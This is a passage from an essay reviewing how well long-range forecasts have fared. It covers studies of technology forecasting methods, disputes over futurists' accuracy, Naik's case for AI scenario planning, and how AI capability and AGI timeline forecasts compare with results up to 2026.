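The forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can score their calibration. Verbal estimates are too vague to use instead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

Muehlhauser listed other problems. Few of the old exercises included a baseline, such as a poll of educated people at the time or an extension of the existing trend, so nobody can tell whether the forecasts were hard. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their work. And because nobody had assigned methods to forecasters at random, a method may look accurate only because it was used on easier questions or by more capable forecasters. Tetlock's studies avoided most of these faults but mainly covered short horizons.

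To get better evidence on long horizons, Muehlhauser commissioned a study from the Tauri team, whose methods he considered unusually transparent. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) drew on 16 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's book and *The Limits to Growth*, and covered economics, population, energy and the environment as well as technology. The team extracted 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years, judged 761 assessable and could check 435. Three of those 435 came from *The Limits to Growth*, and two of the three were successes.

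A forecast counted as a success if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, and "close enough" depended on the horizon:

allowed error = 0.3 × (predicted year − year of the forecast)

A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 could therefore miss by three years in either direction. To work out how often a random guess would succeed, Mullins assumed horizons of anywhere from 1 to 36 years and events spread evenly over 59 years, which is the longest horizon in the sample plus the worst error. The average horizon is then 18.5 years, which allows a window of about 11 years, or close to a fifth of the 59. The study's full calculation gives 21 percent. Here are the results after the team removed 12 failures with extreme errors:

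| Method | Forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 78 | 38 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Models | 107 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 40 | 31% |
| Expert judgement | 58 | 10 | 17% |
| Analysis of existing sources | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| Several methods together | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Random guess | | | 21% |

The study wrongly concludes that all seven methods beat a random guess. Two had success rates of 17 and 13 percent, below the 21 percent expected from chance. The team tested whether each method was significantly *worse* than chance, found that none was, and took this as proof that all were better. By that reasoning, a coin that lands heads four times in ten tosses is biased towards heads, because four is not significantly fewer than five. Trend analysis, models and scenarios do beat chance by a clear margin.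 The 2012 report seems to have tested this correctly, since it did not claim that two methods beat chance even though both scored above it.

Beating the 21 percent baseline is weaker evidence for a method than it seems, because the baseline depends on the range of years in which events are assumed to be possible. If that range were a century, an 11-year window would catch only 11 percent of events by chance, and every method would look better with the same forecasts. Muehlhauser did not find the random-guess baselines convincing in either this study or the one by Fye and colleagues. The timing rule also allows more error for distant forecasts, nine years either way at a horizon of 30 years, so it is hard to interpret the finding that forecasts more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as ten-year ones.

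The ranking of methods depends heavily on a few documents. All but one of the expert forecasts came from a 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, which also supplied the prediction about data storage. Another forecast in the report said that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. Among the quantitative documents, 68 percent of the forecasts in one from NASA succeeded, compared with only 20 percent in one from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The advantage of quantitative forecasts over expert opinion was too large to be luck, but with so few documents it might partly reflect who wrote them and what they were about. Nor did experts prove better at predicting whether something would happen, as Fye and colleagues had found. Only about a third of the events they predicted had happened, compared with two thirds of those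 predicted from quantitative trends.

One Canadian forecast shows a deeper problem with the timing rule, which ignores how far off the predicted figure was. In 1978 someone predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5 percent, 3.3 percentage points higher. But the study treated the forecast as a prediction that employment would first reach 55.2 percent in about 1990. The rule allowed an error of 30 percent of the 12-year horizon, or 3.6 years, so the event had to fall between 1986.4 and 1993.6. Employment had reached 55 percent in 1985, and the study marked the forecast wrong. If employment had instead first reached 55.2 percent in 1987 and risen to 70 percent by 1990, the same rule would have marked the forecast right, although it would have been nearly 15 points too low. The database labeled the forecast "mostly realized",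 but that label had little effect on the main results.

Muehlhauser found errors of this kind in both directions. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space tracking stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it wrong because the stations already had them in 1972. A forecast that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000 predicts no event, so its timing error can't be measured, yet many forecasts like this received a timing error of zero. Nobody has regraded the whole set, so it is unclear whether the true success rates are higher or lower. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thought the forecasts might be worth regrading by another method.

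The same reliance on dates undermines the finding about late predictions. Mullins found no general tendency to be early or late, so the team's three studies found balance, then lateness, then balance. But the team could measure an error in years only if the event had happened. If somebody predicted a machine for 1990 and it still does not exist, the date was certainly too early, yet the forecast is left out of the calculation. This matters most for the experts in the 2018 study. The 19 events they got right had arrived about six years earlier than predicted, on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, but that average leaves out about 40 of their other forecasts, which had no event date to compare. In *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier post based on wide reading rather than a count, Muehlhauser had the opposite impression, that futurists judged well what would become feasible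 but were often too optimistic about when.

### The 2022 dispute over futurists

Three years after Muehlhauser's essay, his colleague Holden Karnofsky tried a simpler approach. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) examines predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky chose them because they had thought about future technology but were famous for their stories, so he would not be selecting people for having been right. The research firm Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction and graded every prediction it could find for correctness and difficulty. Difficulty ran from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend to go on. Most of the predictions were for 30 years or more ahead.

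Asimov and Clarke got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He thought Heinlein's record was bad and many of its correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. He judged the three "mediocre" but far from hopeless, though he admitted he had no clear benchmark for a good score.

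Some of the grades were overturned after readers objected in the comments. Heinlein had written in 1949 that a continent-wide radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb marked this correct. When a reader objected, the data collector agreed to change it to "ambiguous", which the reader still thought too generous. The two also disagreed about whether Heinlein's prediction of early space travel meant any space travel or mass travel. The data collector conceded that most of the entries were extremely far from being questions with clear answers. Another reader of Karnofsky doubted the selection, because science fiction writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly may never have joined the Big Three.

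The blogger Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist predictions*, which started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found a poor record in every case. Luu graded Patrick Dixon 10 percent correct, Ray Kurzweil 7 percent and Michio Kaku 3 percent. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Kurzweil's supporters had claimed 86 percent accuracy for the list of predictions that Luu graded at 7 percent, counting 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. The near misses account for only 8 points of the gap, so most of it comes from disagreement about what the predictions meant and whether they had come true. Karnofsky, relying on other people's assessments of Kurzweil, placed his record between mediocre and fine.

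Luu's account of Kurzweil's errors also qualifies the good results for numeric trends, because one of the trends Kurzweil extended was not in the data. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. According to Luu, the actual rate was about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and a plot of the figures since 1950 shows roughly steady or slowing gains.

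Luu thought that poor predictors applied a few big ideas to everything, much like Tetlock's hedgehogs, while accurate ones knew their subject in depth. The evidence about accurate predictors is weak, because none of the listed futurists had done well and Luu had to pick the good predictors from memory. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100 percent, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. His score may reflect less foresight than Asimov's 50 percent, but the two cannot be compared without a measure of how difficult the predictions were.

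Scoring rules matter even when forecasters set their own deadlines and grade themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual review of artificial intelligence, ends each edition with predictions for the following year. Its *Predictions* gives the results for 69 of them: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48 percent correct, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model. It counts this as a miss because it took more than a year to happen, but a grader who ignored the deadline would have counted it as a hit.

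One of Karnofsky's readers suggested checking what sceptics had said about each prediction at the time and whether their reasons proved right. That would supply some of the missing baseline, since a correct prediction is more impressive if informed people had rejected it. Neither Karnofsky nor Luu had made that comparison.

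## What the reviews implied for predicting AI

Naik's May 2014 post draws no conclusion about when advanced AI will arrive. He discussed that question on 25 July in *Claim: Scenario planning is preferable to quantitative forecasting* (2014), but gave no date and only compared ways of thinking about AI progress.

### How confident anyone could be in 2013

Naik started from Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which opens with a 2009 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Aaronson. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that people would build a self-improving AI within one to ten decades, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Muehlhauser thought the evidence supported neither extreme. According to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*, his essay argues that surveys of experts are unreliable, that hardware trends cannot be used to predict a date without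 considering software, and that software may improve in jumps. Past predictions were no help either. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predicted dates and found that experts' predictions contradicted one another and resembled both non-experts' predictions and those that had already failed.

Muehlhauser's answer was to limit how confident anyone should be. He thought it unreasonable to be 70 percent sure that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70 percent sure that it was more than 100 years away. Counting from May 2013:

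P(AI before mid-2043) < 0.7

P(no AI before mid-2113) < 0.7

He said this constrained his own views "quite a lot", but it still allows very different forecasts. Someone who gives AI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2043 and someone who gives it 5 percent can both satisfy the rule, and they would want very different policies. Surveys of AI researchers from those years also satisfy it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives their median dates for human-level AI as 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent.

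### Naik's case for scenarios

In scenario analysis, an analyst describes several detailed futures and looks for plans that work in all of them. The futures share what the analyst takes as settled and differ on the main uncertainties. The analyst also lists early signs that would show which future is coming true.

Naik preferred scenarios to numerical forecasts for AI because each way of producing a number seemed weak. People who expected AI within decades usually cited Moore's law, the trend of fitting ever more transistors on a chip. Extending trends had done fairly well in the evaluations, and Naik thought it was arguably still the best single method. But Moore's law had held for about 50 years and seemed close to its end, and predicting when AI will arrive also requires a forecast of software. Asking experts seemed worse. Naik thought Tetlock's work showed that unaided expert judgement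 has little value, and that people who had never considered the question would give numbers with "a fake sense of precision". Writing a detailed scenario would at least force them to think about how events depend on one another, though they might come to believe in the scenario they had made up.

Forecasters improve when they find out that they were wrong, which takes too long if the forecast covers a century. Scenarios have the same problem, so Naik proposed building them in steps of 10 to 15 years, with new scenarios branching from the end of each earlier one. The number of branches grows quickly. If progress can be either slow or fast in each 15-year step, seven steps cover about a century and produce 2⁷ = 128 histories. Naik argued that some would merge, because a slow period followed by a fast one may end in the same place as the reverse. If only the number of fast periods mattered,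 the 128 histories would have eight possible endings.

The argument against numerical forecasts is stronger than the argument for scenarios. Naik pointed out that climate scientists, energy analysts and consultants turn to scenarios as horizons lengthen, but admitted that they might do so out of fear of being proved wrong. His May post had reported that "gaming and scenarios" was one of only two methods in the Tauri study that did not convincingly beat random guessing. It is reasonable to defend scenarios as a way to improve plans, whether or not they come true, but that defense needs evidence that people who use them make better plans, and Naik offered none.

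He still thought numerical forecasts were valuable at short range and useful at long range for showing how widely opinions differ. Following Muehlhauser, he recommended stating explicit probabilities, scoring them, and comparing one's forecasts with group averages. He also wanted experts to see historical data and feedback while they were forecasting.

One of the two readers who replied called the choice between numerical forecasts and scenarios a false one and asked why people shouldn't use both. This reader found Naik's argument against numerical forecasts more convincing than the argument for scenarios, and suggested that neither method might be any good, in which case using neither would at least avoid the illusion of understanding. The other reader thought that predicting "human-level AI" from scratch was like predicting humanoid robot servants before the personal computer, and wrote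 that it would be more grounded to ask when computers would become better AI developers than people.

Some forecasters now work much as the second reader suggested. The AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder". *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

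### AI forecasts that have come due

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament of 172 questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had put on what AI went on to achieve:

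| Milestone | Superforecasters | Experts | When AI met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Before the September 2025 grading |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Before the September 2025 grading |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Before the September 2025 grading |

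For the three tests, the milestone is the score that the best system turned out to have when the question closed.

Events with a 2.3 percent chance sometimes happen, so no single row shows that the forecasters were wrong. If the four results had been independent, the chance of seeing them all would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the table is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

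The Olympiad result also depended partly on which problems were set. Systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If another problem had been as hard as the sixth, both systems might have missed gold, though AI would probably have won it soon afterwards. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

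The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than either a rule of "no change" or a simple extension of the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat trend extrapolation. This fits Naik's view that extrapolation is the numerical method to beat. The choice of questions favored the simple rules, though, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule of "no change" would have predicted AI test scores very badly.

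Some evidence supports Naik's belief that feedback improves forecasts. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7 percent on MATH by June 2022. The best model scored about 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that Steinhardt's own later forecasts were closer. The next MATH result, 69.6 percent, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. A result at the 50th percentile would have matched his median exactly. This is the kind of improvement Naik had hoped for, though one forecaster and two tests are not much evidence.

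Forecasters have also done well one year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62 percent forecast, 82 actual) and too high on a test of fixing software bugs (88 forecast, 81 actual). Their worst miss was on revenue. They expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

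Slightly longer-range forecasts of the same mathematics test were much less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviews forecasts he made as a member of the institute's expert panel in 2025. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 94 percent by September 2026.

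The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and their estimates of the risks up to 2100. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. So keeping score, as Naik recommended, can improve short-range forecasts without helping anyone choose between long-range views. No one knows yet whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts, because those forecasts have not come due.

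### A scenario written in 2021

In 2014, Naik knew of no formal scenario analysis of advanced AI. The closest works, such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, dealt with what such an AI would eventually be like and contained little about the next ten years. In August 2021, Kokotajlo published a nearer-term scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He wrote what seemed the most plausible course of events for 2022, then continued year by year to 2026. This was not quite scenario analysis, because he described only one future and did not test plans against several.

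The essay came out more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo reviewed how its predictions had turned out in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had written that revenue would be high enough in 2023 to recover training costs within a year or so. He had expected developers in 2025 to care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer in "bureaucracies", groups of AI processes that call on and check one another. This closely resembles today's AI agents. But he thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, and it got worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps, and conceded that he was probably wrong about this. He also thought developers would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research.

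A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it makes 35 independent claims, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that they all are is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 percent, although on average more than 31 of them will be. It therefore makes more sense to grade the claims than the story. A reader did so in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), with these results:

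| Year described | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

This is an impressive score for such specific claims, though the grader spent only about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. The grader marked wrong the claim that hype would fade in 2024 as chatbots ran short of new users, but a commenter thought it was "completely on the money". The share of correct claims falls each year, as one would expect, but with so few claims this could be chance. If the decline is real, Naik's steps of 10 to 15 years look too long for AI.

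The grader used the same 0-to-2 scale that Arb had used for the science fiction writers. The predictions counted in the table average 1.3, compared with 0.82 for Asimov's. But Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, while Kokotajlo was predicting at most three and a half years ahead for the years in the table.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo that "He got it all right", then lists exceptions. The post was launching his next scenario, which was a reason to be generous. The selection problem that readers raised about Sinick's cases also applies here. People still discuss "What 2026 Looks Like" because so much of it came true, and nobody has counted the scenarios from 2021 that failed and were forgotten.

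Kokotajlo agrees with the reader who told Naik to do both. He calls scenarios a complement to numerical forecasts, and says that writing one can show that an outlandish outcome follows from a series of sensible steps, or that a plausible one is inconsistent. It can also raise new questions. He says he thought about how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings only because he had reached that point in the story.

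### Have AI forecasts been too late?

The Tauri team's 2012 report found that technology forecasts more often set dates too late than too early. Recent AI forecasts seem to show the same pattern. The most extreme case is a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem comparable in standing to a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes.

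Older and broader predictions were often too early instead. *Timeline of AI timelines* includes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the six predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI systematically sooner than later predictions did. Some recent predictions were also too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that AI would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score at that point was 37.2 percent. Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had underestimated the pace of progress.

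The evidence may suggest that people set dates too late for narrow, measurable tasks and too early for machines that can do everything, but it can't establish this, because the direction of the error depends on how the grader picks forecasts. A prediction that something will happen "by 2025" can fail only by being too early. A grader who starts from events that have happened leaves out unfulfilled predictions, as the Tauri team did in its timing calculations. The Olympiad question, for example, asked for a year, so it could be settled in 2025 only because AI succeeded that soon. Questions about later milestones are still open, and some of the dates forecast for them may turn out to be too early.

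The tournament's next answers, due in 2030, may not help much in judging whether superforecasters or experts forecast better. One question is whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, both groups will have been badly wrong. If he does not, their Brier scores on the question will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, a difference so small that it would hardly favour either group.

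### How far apart forecasts are in 2026

Part of the disagreement about dates comes from definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, compares two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. The RAND team reach nearly the same position as Naik, and advise governments to use AGI forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date.

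The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more exact definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The institute asked whether most of its panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, when. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and a median year of 2050, while superforecasters gave 80 percent and 2047.

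If AGI arrives this century, the experts gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8, for the chance that AGI arrives this century at all, gives roughly 20, 40 and 60 percent, so a typical expert would give AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because medians from different questions need not belong to the same person. It is also within the limits on confidence that Muehlhauser set in 2013.

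Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI far sooner. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he expects it in two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a Chinese report of the same interview, says he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Four months earlier, his estimate was three to five years.

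Different definitions do not explain this gap of about twenty years. Hassabis's standard for what the machine must be able to do is at least as demanding as the institute's. The institute also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and the agreement of a majority of the panel, which might add a few years. As a rough correction for company leaders' optimism, Todd suggests assuming that what they expect in six months will take between six and eighteen. Stretching Hassabis's estimate in the same proportion gives a range from 2028 to 2035, still before the year by which the experts see a one-in-four chance. But Todd's correction comes from predictions over a year and a half, and nobody has tested it on longer ones.

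The panel's short-range forecasts have again underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the spring 2026 survey, the experts predicted the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median was 3 hours and 24 minutes. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.
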